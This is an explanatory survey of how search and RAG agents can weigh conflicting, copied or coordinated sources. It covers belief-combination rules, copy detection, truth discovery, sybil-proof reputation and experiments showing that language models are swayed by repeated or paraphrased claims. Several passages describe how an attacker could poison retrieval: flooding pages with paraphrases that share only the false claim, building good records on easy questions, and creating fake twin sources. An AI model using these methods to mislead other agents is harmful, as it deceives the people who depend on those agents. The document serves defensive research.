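The formula comes from the variance of the average, which is σ²/n when the n readings have independent errors of variance σ². If every pair of errors has correlation r, that variance is multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)r. With r = 0.2, ten sources are equivalent to about 3.6 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to about 4.8. Adding more sources can never raise this above 1/r, which is 5. If each reading has a standard error of 1, the average of a hundred has a standard error of about 0.46, instead of the 0.1 it would have if the errors were independent. Even a correlation of 0.02 makes a hundred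 sources equivalent to only about 34 independent ones.

As a rough guide, an agent can replace the number of pages in the running example with the effective number. With r = 0.2, the ordinary pages are worth at most 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, so they cannot outweigh the careful source, however many there are. The guide is rough because the formula describes averages, not reports of A or B. The agent also has to estimate r from how the same sources did on many other questions.

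The pattern of votes can show whether voters copied. Take again the voters who all copy one page on a fifth of questions, and suppose a hundred of them unanimously choose B. Voters who are right only 60% of the time would almost never all agree if they worked separately, so they almost certainly copied, and their agreement gives a ratio of only 1.5 in favour of B. If they split 60 to 40 in favour of B, they can't all have copied the same page, and the lead of 20 votes gives a ratio of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. The divided vote is therefore much stronger evidence for B than the unanimous one. However, more accurate voters might well agree unanimously without copying, and a flooder could plant a few dissenting pages to make the rest look independent.

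### Combining evidence when the overlap is unknown

Copies distort belief functions in a similar way. If one page gives an agent a belief of 0.6 in 1931 and the agent counts that page five times, Dempster's rule raises the belief to 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 0.99.

The rule assumes that sources are independent. In his slides *Information Fusion using Belief Functions*, the computer scientist Thierry Denœux counts non-overlapping random samples from a population as distinct evidence, but not the opinions of people with overlapping experiences. When sources overlap, one can either model how they interact or use a rule that tolerates repetition. Such a rule should be idempotent, meaning that exact repetition changes nothing. Destercke and Dubois, in *Idempotent merging of Belief Functions*, describe this as the usual requirement when it isn't clear how the sources depend on one another. *Idempotent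 conjunctive and disjunctive combination of belief functions by distance minimization* recommends this property for networks in which nobody can always track where information came from, which is also true of much of the web.

Averaging is idempotent, but extra copies of one source can still outweigh the other sources. Denœux (2007), in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions Induced by Non Distinct Bodies of Evidence*, proposes the cautious rule, which is both idempotent and associative, so the order of the pages doesn't matter. The rule breaks each source's mass function into simple pieces, each of which puts some mass on one set of answers and the rest on "don't know". Where several sources have pieces supporting the same set, it keeps only the strongest. It then combines the pieces for different sets in the usual way. If one page puts 0.6 on 1931 and another puts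 0.8, the cautious rule gives 0.8, while Dempster's rule gives 0.92.

The cautious rule prevents many equally convincing pages from outweighing a single page that is just as convincing. Suppose one genuine page puts 0.9 on A and any number of planted pages put 0.9 on B. After rescaling, A and B each get 0.47, with 0.05 on "don't know". Under Dempster's rule, two planted pages were enough to raise B to 0.91. But under the cautious rule, a single planted page can also raise B to 0.91 if the agent finds it convincing enough to put 0.99 on B, so an attacker gains more by making one page more convincing than by publishing many similar ones.

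The cautious rule understates the evidence when sources are independent. If five separate investigations each support 1931 at 0.6, the rule still gives 0.6, though together they justify 0.99. An agent that knows something about the sources' origins can reduce this error by using the cautious rule within each group of possibly related pages and Dempster's rule between groups. If three reprints of one story and two separate reports all support 1931 at 0.6, there are three groups, and the result is 1 − 0.4³, or 0.94.

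Covariance intersection, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann introduced in 1997, does a similar job for measurements. For two estimates x₁ and x₂ of one number, with variances v₁ and v₂, the combined estimate x and its variance v are:

1/v = ω/v₁ + (1 − ω)/v₂

x/v = ωx₁/v₁ + (1 − ω)x₂/v₂

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1, and the user normally chooses it to make v as small as possible. For bell curves, this method is the same as the logarithmic pool. The method never understates the uncertainty, however strongly the errors are correlated, provided each source has stated its own error honestly.

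If two readings of 19 and 21 each have a standard error of 1, covariance intersection with equal weights gives 20 ± 1, while the usual method, which assumes independence, gives 20 ± 0.71. For a single number, covariance intersection never gives a smaller error than the better of the two sources, so confirmation from an independent source does not reduce the error. It helps more when the sources are precise about different things. Suppose one source locates a ship to within 1 kilometre north to south and 3 kilometres east to west, and another does the reverse. Covariance intersection gives about 1.3 kilometres in both directions, compared with 0.95 if the sources are treated as independent.

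Covariance intersection doesn't resolve conflicts, however. Readings of 10 and 30 with equal weights give 20 ± 1, which again matches neither source. Like the cautious rule, it protects against repetition but favors sources that overstate their precision. A planted reading that claims a smaller error than all the others gets all the weight, because that makes v smallest.

### How shared mistakes reveal copying

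An agent that could detect copies could discount them and still count independent confirmation. In *Integrating Conflicting Data*, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009) developed a method for detecting copies based on the mistakes that sources share. Two good sources will often give the same correct answer, since there is only one, but they are much less likely to make the same mistake independently, because there are usually many ways to be wrong.

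The method compares two sources on many items. Let ε be the chance that a source working alone gets an item wrong, n the number of possible wrong answers, and c the share of a copier's answers that it copied. Each item then multiplies the odds of copying by one of these factors:

- The sources give the same correct answer: 1 + cε/(1 − ε).
- The sources give the same wrong answer: cn/ε + 1 − c.
- The sources give different answers: 1 − c.

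Dong and colleagues used ε = 0.2, n = 100 and c = 0.8 in their main test, which makes the factors 1.2, about 400, and 0.2. They started from a 20% chance that any two sources were dependent. Ten shared correct answers with no disagreements raise that chance to 61%. If one of the ten is a shared mistake instead, the chance rises to 99.8%.

Identifying the copiers depends on knowing which answers are wrong, and vice versa, so the algorithm alternates between estimating the two. In the paper's example, five sources list the employers of five computer scientists. The first source is entirely correct, while the fourth and fifth copied from the third and introduced some errors of their own. A simple majority vote gets three employers wrong. In the first round, the algorithm puts the probability of copying between the first two sources at 0.87 because they share three answers. But it assigns even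 higher probabilities to copying among the other three, so it discounts their votes and revises its answers. The first two sources now share only answers that look correct, and the probability of copying between them falls to 0.18. This version gets four of the five employers right, and a version that also estimates each source's accuracy gets all five.

The algorithm discounts suspected copies instead of deleting them, since a copier may have found some answers itself. Three sources that agree, with a 40% chance of dependence between each pair, count as 1 + 0.68 + 0.46 = 2.14 votes. If the dependence is certain, they count as 1.24 votes, and adding more copies never raises the total above 1.25.

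Dong and colleagues tested the method on author lists from 877 online bookstores. The data covered 1,263 books, with an average of 19 listings and four different author lists per book. They checked the results against the covers of 100 randomly chosen books.

| Method | Correct author lists out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 71 |
| Estimating accuracy only | 79 |
| Detecting copying only | 83 |
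| Both | 87 |
| Both, with credit for similar author lists | 89 |

The last step corrected only two more books, which could be chance, but the overall gain is large. The combined method and the simple majority disagreed on 143 books in the full data, and the combined method was right on 119 of them and the majority on 15. In simulations with many copiers, estimating accuracy without detecting copying did worse than a simple majority, because sources that repeat one another's mistakes make one another look accurate.

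The bookstores also provide a small test of Coady's claim that followers choose well. The ten stores with the most suspected copiers had an estimated average accuracy of 0.75, compared with 0.61 for the 46 stores the researchers could check best. So copiers tended to choose better stores. But the most-copied store had an accuracy of only 0.55, and a majority vote among the ten got just 58% of the author lists right.

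### Fabrications that share only one claim

Dong and colleagues also simulated deliberate deception by adding a group of falsifiers, one leader and followers who copied from it, to 25 honest sources, 20 of which were also copiers. When the followers copied everything, even 1,000 falsifiers couldn't overturn one true value. When the leader was wrong on half the other items and the followers copied only half of its answers and filled in the rest at random, six falsifiers were enough. If the leader was right about everything else and the followers copied 80% of its answers, four could overturn one value, though overturning five took more than 700. The method is therefore better at catching sources that often give false values than sources that are accurate on almost everything else.

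Someone using a language model to flood the web with pages can easily exploit this weakness. Near-duplicate detectors, like the one Metales and colleagues ran on news articles, compare wording, so thorough paraphrasing can defeat them. Dong and colleagues' method compares answers, so rewording alone does not defeat it. But a model can also give each page different, correct background facts, so that the pages share only the false claim. The agent can treat that claim as a shared mistake only if it already knows the claim is false.

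Ordinary web pages also often share too few facts for the method to work well. Two pages about a factory may have only three or four in common. Even among the bookstores, only 2,916 of about 385,000 pairs had at least ten books in common, and the researchers reported suspected copying only among those pairs. A shared mistake is also weaker evidence of copying when few wrong answers are possible. With two possible wrong answers instead of a hundred, the factor of 400 falls to about 8. Popular misconceptions weaken the evidence too. If half the people who get an item wrong give the same answer, the factor is about 16 at most, and honest sources can look like copiers.

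An agent that can't detect copying can require evidence of independence before it counts a page as a separate source. Goldman's two routes suggest what to look for, such as an interview, a document that other pages don't cite, or a reasoned check of an earlier report. Fifty pages that give 1932 without citing a source would then count as one source, while a page that cites the factory's opening notice would count as another. This keeps a well-documented minority view from being outnumbered by unsupported assertions, but it also undercounts pages by honest writers who don't say where they got their facts. A fabricator can also invent an opening notice, so the agent should try to find the notice itself before counting the page separately.

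## Estimating which sources are reliable

Once an agent knows which pages are independent, it must decide how much weight to give each one. In the running example, the careful source is right 95% of the time and each ordinary page 60% of the time. An agent on the web has to estimate these accuracy rates itself, usually without knowing which of a source's past claims were true.

### Truth discovery

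Truth discovery methods estimate the answers and the reliability of the sources together. They start with a guess at how reliable each source is, then give higher scores to claims made by more reliable sources. Next they rescore each source by how believable its claims are, and they repeat both steps until the scores settle. Dong and colleagues' bookstore method worked this way and also detected copying between sources.

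Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, use one of the simplest versions. Every source i starts with a weight vᵢ of 1, and the program then repeats two steps:

1. For each question, choose the answer whose supporters have the largest total weight.
2. For each source, compute

wᵢ = (answers from source i that match the chosen ones) / (questions that source i answers)

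vᵢ = N wᵢ − 1

N is the largest number of different answers the sources could give, which equals the number of sources if each gives a different answer. A source that guesses among N equally likely answers is right 1/N of the time and gets a weight of 0.

The choice of N affects how many ordinary pages it takes to outvote the careful source. The running example has two possible answers, so N should be 2. The careful source then gets a weight of 0.9 and each ordinary page gets 0.2, so five ordinary pages outvote the careful source with a combined weight of 1.0. If N is instead set to the number of sources, three ordinary pages are enough, because their combined weight is 4.2 and the careful source's is 2.8. Under Bayes' rule, eight ordinary pages are needed.

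Other methods differ mainly in the formulas for the two steps. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the statistical forerunner in 1979, to estimate how often doctors make mistakes without knowing the patients' true condition. Their method gives each answer a probability instead of choosing one. For each source, it also estimates how often the source gives each answer when a particular answer is true, which can show that one doctor diagnoses a disease too readily.

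TruthFinder, which Xiaoxin Yin, Jiawei Han and Philip Yu published in 2007, applied the idea to websites. A site's trust is the average confidence of its claims. Each supporting site raises a claim's basic confidence just as it would raise belief under Dempster's rule, so five sites with a trust of 0.6 again give 0.99. Because sites copy one another, TruthFinder includes a damping factor to reduce such figures, but it treats copied and independent support alike.

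Most of these methods assume that each question has one true answer. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that some also count a source's claim as a vote against every other answer, which can penalise a source unfairly. If most pages about Michael Jordan give the basketball player's birth year, a page that correctly gives the professor's birth year is treated as wrong and loses trust.

### Three honest sources and five coordinated ones

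Suppose eight sources answer four questions. Three are honest and occasionally make mistakes, independently of one another. One person controls the other five, which all answer the first two questions correctly and share a planted answer to each of the last two.

| Source | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest 1 | true | true | true | true |
| Honest 2 | true | true | true | mistake |
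| Honest 3 | true | mistake | true | true |
| Each of the five | true | true | planted | planted |

With equal weights, the planted answers win question 3 by 5 to 3 and question 4 by 5 to 2. The five coordinated sources now match the winner on every question, so each gets an estimated reliability of 100% and a weight of 8 × 1 − 1 = 7. Honest 1 and Honest 2 match two winners and get a weight of 3, while Honest 3 matches one and gets 1. In the next round, these weights widen the planted answer's win on question 3 from 5–3 to 35–7, and further rounds change nothing.

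Suppose the agent adds two questions whose answers it already knows, perhaps from official records. The honest sources answer both correctly, and the five give planted answers to both. If the agent holds the two known answers fixed but still starts from equal weights, its estimate of the five's reliability falls only to 67%, and the planted answer still wins question 3 by 21.7 to 11.7.

The result changes if the agent uses the known answers to set the starting weights. Each honest source then starts at 7 and each of the five at −1. The true answers win all six questions, and they still win after the agent rescores every source on all of them.

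| Source | Actual accuracy on six questions | Estimate from equal weights | Estimate from known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest 1 | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| Honest 2 | 83% | 67% | 83% |
| Honest 3 | 83% | 50% | 83% |
| Each of the five | 33% | 67% | 33% |

Both sets of estimates are stable, so running the loop for longer can't reveal which one is right.

Questions with known answers help expose an attacker's sources only if those sources answer them wrong. If the five sources had answered both test questions truthfully, they would have been rated as reliable as the honest ones at the start of question 3 and won it by 35 to 21. A group that tells the truth at random half the time has a one in four chance of passing two test questions. Its members all pass or fail together, so five good records are no better evidence of reliability than one.

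### Unknown reliability in Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule can treat a source's reliability as one more unknown. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, compare two ways of doing this. In the simpler one, which Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed in 2003, a source is either perfectly reliable or answers at random. Let ρ be the probability that it is reliable, and p the agent's probability for a claim before the source makes it. If there are two possible answers and an unreliable source picks either with equal probability, then:

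likelihood ratio of the report = (1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)

probability that the source is reliable, after the report = pρ / (pρ + (1 − ρ)/2)

In the running example, ρ is 0.9 for the careful source and 0.2 for an ordinary page.

A sharp contradiction can lower trust in both sources. Suppose two sources each have a probability ρ = 0.5 of being reliable, and one says a factory opened in 1931 while the other says 1932. Before they reported, four possibilities were equally likely: both were reliable, only the first was, only the second was, or neither was. The contradiction rules out both being reliable and leaves the other three possibilities equally likely, so each source's probability of being reliable falls from a half to a third. If they had agreed, it would have risen to 60%. When two equally trusted sources contradict each other, the agent must consider each more likely unreliable than reliable,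 however much it trusted them before.

When two sources contradict each other, the one the agent trusts less loses more credibility. If one ordinary page contradicts the careful source, the probability that the careful source is reliable falls from 90% to 88%, and the ordinary page's falls from 20% to 2%. This helps protect the agent against a stray planted page, but it also means that an unknown source that is correct loses almost all its credibility when it contradicts an established one.

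Enough ordinary pages can reverse the effect. If twelve of them contradict the careful source and the agent treats them as independent, the careful source's probability of being reliable falls to 12%, while each page's rises to 29%. If one person wrote all twelve, that person has changed the agent's answer and also made it trust the careful source less on later questions.

### Judging sources by one's own beliefs

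Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, distinguish two ways to estimate a source's reliability. An outcome-based estimate compares the source's past reports with what turned out to be true, as when a manufacturer tries out a pregnancy test on many women before selling it. An expectation-based estimate compares the reports with what the agent currently believes. For example, if somebody tells you the earth is flat, you trust them less, even though you haven't checked the claim.

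An agent that applies expectation-based estimates one report at a time can lock in an early error, even though these estimates seem sensible and experiments suggest that people use them. Suppose a single source, with ρ = 0.5, reports A four times and then B four times on the same question. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a source that contradicts itself can't be reliable, so the agent should ignore it and return to 50%.

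An agent that updates after each report gets a different result. After four reports of A, it considers A 99.6% likely and the source 84% likely to be reliable. The first report of B lowers the agent's confidence in A to 95%. It also lowers its confidence in the source to 4%, because B now seems so unlikely. The remaining reports of B therefore have almost no effect, and the agent ends about 95% sure of A. If the source had reported B first, the agent would have ended about 95% sure of B.

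The error comes from reusing the updated figures as if the agent's belief in A and its trust in the source were separate, when each depends on the other. Merdes and colleagues point out that an agent can avoid this by keeping every report and recalculating from the beginning. But the result then depends on the agent's initial trust in the source, however many reports arrive, so they doubt that this counts as learning whom to trust.

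Merdes and colleagues also simulated agents that received ten reports from one source. Both Bayesian models were about as accurate as an agent that assumed the source was right 66% of the time and never revised this figure. Neither model could learn that a source was consistently wrong if it started out trusting the source slightly, because it judged the false reports against beliefs that those reports had shaped. Giving the agents accurate information about how often such claims are true helped only in some conditions.

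The problem can get worse when agents also learn from one another. *Knowledge through social networks* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2024) simulated groups of 30, 60 or 90 agents that received evidence about one claim, and some could also tell their neighbours what they believed. A group counted as polarised if at least one agent was over 99.9% sure the claim was true and another was over 99.9% sure it was false. Without communication, agents with fixed trust never polarised, but agents that judged sources by their own beliefs sometimes did. Communication made polarisation more common for both kinds of agent, especially in larger groups.

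von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, followed such groups over time. When the evidence was right 66% of the time, agents that revised their trust were more accurate at first, but those with fixed trust later overtook them. Some groups split into stable camps, because an agent could come to distrust a source so much that it took the source's reports as evidence for the opposite.

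These agents aimed only for accuracy, so beliefs can become entrenched without bias. However, the agents treated their neighbours as independent, which probably made the entrenchment worse, and Hahn and colleagues found that judging sources by one's beliefs improved accuracy in some conditions. Still, a search agent makes the same mistake if it reads planted pages first and then trusts later pages less because they disagree. It is safer to give unknown sources a moderate, fixed level of trust until the agent can check some of their claims.

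Truth discovery has a similar weakness. It scores sources by their agreement with the current consensus instead of with one agent's beliefs, which is how the five coordinated sources got their perfect scores.

### Fake identities

Joseph Singleton and Richard Booth have studied truth discovery with axioms. Their symmetry axiom requires that the names of the sources make no difference. A second axiom requires that extra support for a claim count in its favor, and a third requires that the ranking of answers to one question depend only on what sources say about that question. Any method that satisfies all three must rank the answers to each question by how many sources support them, so it cannot also satisfy their coherence axiom, under which sources gain trust by making believable claims and claims become more believable when trusted sources make them.

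The third axiom is the natural one to drop, since learning from a source's record means using its answers to other questions. But an attacker can then build a good record on easy questions and give a false answer on the target question, instead of outnumbering the honest sources there.

Traupman describes a symmetric reputation system as one where relabelling the participants doesn't change their reputations. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no useful symmetric system can resist fake identities, which computer scientists call sybils.

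In the proof, an attacker creates a fake twin for every participant and has the twins rate one another exactly as the originals do. A system that ignores names can't tell the two groups apart, so the most trusted participant's twin gets the same reputation as the original.

The same attack works against truth discovery. An attacker can create a fake source for each real one, copying its whole record except the answer to the target question. The true and false answers then have equally good support, and one more fake source makes the false answer win. Adding questions with known answers doesn't help, because the fake sources copy the correct answers to those too. The attack is harder if sources have to build their records over time, before anyone knows which questions the agent will check.

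The theorem doesn't apply if an agent starts with some sources it trusts and lets trust spread outward from them, for example through citations. The twins can still praise one another, but they have no link to the trusted sources unless one of those sources makes a mistake. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* notes that Cheng and Friedman also proved that certain asymmetric systems of this kind resist fake identities.

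One such approach uses maximum flow. It treats each link as a pipe whose width is the amount of trust it carries, and a site's reputation is the most that can flow to it from the trusted sources. If the only link to an attacker's site has a width of 0.2, none of the fake sites behind it can have a reputation above 0.2. But a hundred fake sites with 0.2 each would have a total weight of 20 in a vote. To prevent this, the agent has to calculate the flow to all of an answer's supporters together, which limits the fake sites' combined weight to 0.2.

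This protection also denies reputation to honest newcomers, because the agent can't distinguish an accurate new site that no trusted source has cited from a fake. Giving every newcomer a little trust would help, but an attacker could then collect that trust again with each new name it creates. Stokkink, writing about networks whose members do work for one another, formally requires reputation to start at zero, and considers giving well-known identities a head start as one practical way around the resulting deadlock.

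Another option is to put a barrier on creating new identities. Traupman mentions fees, required computation and the puzzles that websites use to block automated sign-ups. The barrier has to deter someone who needs a thousand identities without deterring someone who needs one. The web has no such barrier beyond the price of a domain name, so an unknown source with a correct minority view usually needs a citation from a trusted source or evidence that the agent can check directly.

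### RA-RAG

Hwang and colleagues built their version of truth discovery into a system called Reliability-Aware RAG, or RA-RAG. Before answering users' questions, the system estimates each source's reliability by running the loop described above on a set of test questions without known answers. For each user question, it then consults sources from most to least reliable. A language model generates a separate answer from each source's documents, or outputs "I don't know", and a filter discards answers that the documents don't support. The system stops once it has usable answers from four sources. It then groups answers with the same meaning and takes a vote weighted by the sources' estimated reliability.

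In one of the paper's examples, two sources gave November 2018 as the return date of a television series, and one gave November 2017. Majority voting therefore gave 2018. RA-RAG had estimated the first two sources to be 26% and 32% reliable and the third to be 89% reliable, so it selected 2017, which was correct. Good reliability estimates can therefore help an agent find the correct answer even when most sources contradict it.

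With 1,000 simulated sources, stopping at four cut the text that the model processed for each question by 99%, while accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%. Stopping early also limits flooding, since the system never reads low-ranked sources if enough higher-ranked ones have answered. But a correct source that ranks fifth among those with an answer has no influence.

The main attack test used nine sources, one to seven of them adversaries. Adversaries gave true information 10% of the time, and the other sources 90%. Simple majority voting became much less accurate with more than four adversaries, while RA-RAG remained accurate.

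This attacker is easier to detect than one that lies only about its target, because it lies about almost everything, including the 200 questions used to estimate reliability. The loop would also fail against a coordinated majority, as it did with the five sources.

Hwang and colleagues also tested the estimates on real claims by two politicians and posts by one social media account, using news search results to check them.

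| Source | Claims | Actually true | Estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 16.5% | 17.5% |
| Politician B | 104 | 60.6% | 53.9% |
| User A | 244 | 73.8% | 66.0% |

The estimates are close, but the politicians' claims came from a fact-checking site, so other outlets had probably covered many of them. The paper acknowledges that specialised topics would be harder because there are fewer sources to compare. It also warns that someone could hack a reliable account and publish falsehoods that would be trusted until the estimates are next updated.

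### ReliableRAG

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReliableRAG*, score individual statements instead of sources. Their system is for questions that require several facts from different documents, where one false fact can spoil the whole chain of reasoning. A language model first breaks each document into triples, such as (Donald Duck, creation year, 1934). Another model uses its own knowledge to rate each triple's credibility from 0 to 10. The system then ranks the triples by

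reliability = α × relevance to the question + (1 − α) × credibility

with α = 0.4. A third model links the best triples into chains, one fact at a time, and the final answer draws on the five most promising chains.

In the tests, an attacker plants one to three documents per question, all supporting the same wrong answer, among 10 or 20 genuine Wikipedia documents. The table shows how often the Llama 3 8B model's answers exactly matched the reference answer on three question sets. "Exclusion" means dropping documents that the rating model scores too low.

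| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG, nothing planted | 49.9% | 23.5% | 18.9% |
| Plain RAG, one planted document | 19.3% | 12.5% | 3.3% |
| Exclusion, one planted document | 38.6% | 23.4% | 15.3% |
| ReliableRAG, one planted document | 40.3% | 29.9% | 19.5% |
| ReliableRAG with ideal scores, one planted document | 53.4% | 45.4% | 29.1% |

The last row is an upper bound because the researchers gave genuine documents a score of 10 and planted ones a score of 1, as if the system already knew which were which. With the rating model's own scores, ReliableRAG still recovers much of the lost accuracy, but on HotpotQA it beats simple exclusion by less than two percentage points.

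The ratings are the system's weak point. The rating model scores a genuine document higher than a planted one about 86% of the time, but for single triples the figure is only 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure for triples is lower partly because planted documents also contain true statements, which the test counts as low-credibility. In a simplified version of the system, replacing the default rating model with a larger one raised accuracy on HotpotQA from 34.4% to 41.3%.

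The system rates each triple by its content, so a claim's credibility doesn't depend on how many pages make it. But the ratings are based on the model's expectations, which creates the risk that Hahn and colleagues describe. A true claim may get a low score if it is newer than the model's training data or corrects a popular misconception, and an attacker does best by planting a falsehood that the model already rates as plausible.

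## How language models weigh contradictory documents

Many RAG systems and search agents put conflicting documents into one prompt and leave the language model to weigh them, with no separate step that scores sources or combines their claims. Researchers therefore have to find out how the model weighs documents by experiment, changing one feature of the documents at a time and checking whether the answer changes.

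Among the first studies, *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie et al., 2023) found that models favour documents that match what they learned in training. According to *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026), that study and Jin et al. (2024) also found that models tend to follow the majority. According to Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman (2026), Wan et al. (2024) found that models mostly follow the documents most relevant to the question and largely ignore marks of credibility such as the publisher.

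More recent experiments, which separate these influences better, show that a source's name does affect the answer, but that repetition can easily override this effect.

### Named sources and repeated claims

Schuster and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They started from descriptions of 373 fictional people, buildings, organisations and other things, so that no model could know the facts from its training. They then made altered versions in which one detail, such as a date of birth, had a different but equally plausible value, which gave them 7,440 conflicting pairs.

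Each model saw both versions as tables and had to choose between the two values, A and B. The researchers recorded the probability of A when the prompt named no sources, and again when it attributed each table to an invented source. The measure of preference is the difference:

source preference = P(A, sources named) − P(A, no sources named)

If a model assigns 50% to value A when no sources are shown, and 65% when A is attributed to a government agency and B to a social media user, its preference for the agency is 15 percentage points. Subtracting the no-source figure removes any preference for the value itself. Each pair also appeared in both orders, so that a tendency to pick the first table would not be mistaken for trust in a source.

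All 13 models gave more weight to a table with a named source than to one marked as having no source. Overall, the models ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last, and 11 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Asking a model which source it considers more credible is an imperfect way to discover these preferences, because in 38 of 195 comparisons the stated preference was the reverse of the one the model showed when it settled a conflict.

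The evidence doesn't settle many of these questions. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", seven of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 4%, whether or not the prompt named sources. Only two models ever gave it more than 50%.

In the most important test, one government agency disagreed with social media users. The researchers strengthened the social media side in three ways and measured how far the preference moved from a baseline of one user and one table.

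| Support for the social media answer | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| One user's table, shown twice | 30.0 points |
| Two users, each with an identical table | 33.9 points |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 points |

All the models switched to the social media answer under either of the first two arrangements, but they kept the government's answer when two users were named above a single table.

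A copy adds no evidence, so showing one user's table twice should have changed nothing. The other two arrangements both involve two users, so they should have had equal effects. The models responded strongly to how often the text appeared but only weakly to how many users it came from. A gain of 30 points takes an answer from 50% to 80%, so the models treated a copy roughly as they should treat an independent source that is right 80% of the time.

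Repeating a table with no source also made the models prefer it to a table with a named source. When Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess each source's credibility and disregard simple repetition, the effect shrank, but in most cases the original ranking didn't return.

### Training a model to ignore copies

Further training worked better than instructions. Schuster and colleagues made two versions of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. One version, the teacher, stayed fixed. The other, the student, learned to give the teacher's answers even when the student's prompt contained a repeated table. If D measures how far apart two sets of answer probabilities are, the training minimised

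0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

The first term keeps the student's ordinary source preferences close to the teacher's. The second penalises the student whenever repetition moves its answer.

The researchers trained the student model on conflicts between newspapers and private individuals, then tested it on conflicts between government agencies and social media users. In the test, they also prompted it to consider credibility. When a government table conflicted with a repeated table that had no source, the effect of repetition fell 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.6. The student kept 72.5% of the original preference for the government. When the repeated table came from a social media user, the effect fell from 33.2 points to 7.2.

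Like an idempotent rule, the trained model may give too little weight to independent confirmation, because nothing in the training rewards it for becoming more confident when a second source agrees. The training also used exact copies, which a simple program could have deleted beforehand. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge this but note that duplicates are much harder to remove from a realistic collection.

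The experiments are also limited because the models had to pick an option immediately, whereas a search agent usually reasons and writes an answer in its own words. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, found that step-by-step reasoning moved the average probability of an answer by less than half a point. That is only mild evidence that reasoning doesn't help, because Naphade asked for the reasoning after the model had answered. Models that reason before they answer might do better.

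### Paraphrases and anonymous assertions

An attacker can paraphrase a document instead of repeating it word for word, so it matters whether paraphrases have the same effect as exact copies. Naphade collected 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 web documents that argue for one side or the other. In one test, a model answered from memory and then received up to ten documents against its answer, either separate documents or paraphrases of a single one.

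All four models changed their answers more often in response to the paraphrases than to separate documents. A Gemini 2.5 model did so for 75.6% of questions with the paraphrases and 63.7% with separate documents, and Llama 3.1 70B did so for 69.8% and 62.9%. With only one or two documents, however, separate ones changed Llama's answers more often, and the paraphrases overtook them as the number grew.

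Some of this difference may come from style. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and earlier work that Schuster and colleagues cite found that language models favour model-written text. The separate documents were ordinary web pages, and three quarters of the collection had a "weak" rating for evidence quality. A fairer comparison would have had the same model rewrite the separate documents too.

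Repetition had less influence when the prompt began with one document on each side. Llama changed its answer less often, and separate documents influenced it more than paraphrases did, although paraphrases still had more influence on smaller models in some tests. Retrieving even one dissenting document therefore seems to offer some protection against repetition, but that protection is lost if so many pages repeat a claim that no dissenting page appears in the search results.

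Repeating a claim sways language models even when the claim is attributed to no one. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) asked six small open-weight models multiple-choice questions, showed them six lines asserting a wrong answer, and asked again. The table shows how often the models abandoned an initially correct answer.

| What the model saw before answering again | Correct answers abandoned |
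|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| "The answer is B", six times, no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same claim, worded differently each time | 65.9% |
| The same claim from six numbered people | 57.4% |
| The same claim from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |
| The same claim inside a "corrupted log" | 67.7% |
| The same claim inside a "retrieved reference" | 80.4% |

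Attributing the bare assertion to six people made it slightly less persuasive, and calling the text a corrupted log made almost no difference. Presenting it as a retrieved reference was as effective as attributing it to a panel of professors, which is worrying for RAG, where every document arrives in that form. Repeating true assertions corrected 63.1% of wrong answers. The models had at most 9 billion parameters, so the percentages may not hold for the much larger models used in commercial agents.

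Repeating a claim doesn't seem to sway models by making the claim easier to understand. Ross and colleagues, in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, asked small models about fictional events when all the documents supported the same answer. Extra copies or paraphrases of one document didn't significantly improve accuracy, but adding different kinds of documents, such as a news story and a blog post about the same event, improved it by 17% to 47%. Copies are harmful when documents disagree and the model has to choose between claims.

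### The pull of memory

The early finding about memory also holds up, and it limits how far any set of documents can shift a model's answer. Naphade gave ten Llama and Qwen models all the documents for and against each question, and measured how far the probability of "yes" moved from the model's initial answer. It moved less in larger models. Naphade's fitted trend falls from 18 points at 1 billion parameters to about 12 at 70 billion, although size explained less than half of the variation.

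A model that is less swayed by documents is harder to mislead about familiar subjects but also harder to correct. Among the three Qwen models that Hu and Qu tested, the larger ones gave in to repeated wrong answers more often, so resistance doesn't always increase with size.

Agents often search because a question concerns something the model never learned. In those cases, the model has no prior knowledge to offset the influence of the documents' number, order and labels.

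### Position and unreported conflicts

Kurfalı and Östling (2025), in *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, asked language models about an invented country, Xaltruvia, so that the models could not answer from memory. They inserted three contradictory statements about it, such as three different capitals, into a Wikipedia text of about 5,000 words. They varied how often each statement appeared, its position and the topic of the surrounding text.

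Repeating a statement made all eight open-weight models analysed in detail more likely to favour it, but by very different amounts. Five repetitions multiplied a statement's odds against another statement by 63 in Llama 3.1 8B and by 2.3 in Llama 3.3 70B. If nothing else distinguished the three statements, each would have a one-in-three chance, and repeating one of them five times would raise its chance to about 97% in the smaller model and 54% in the larger one.

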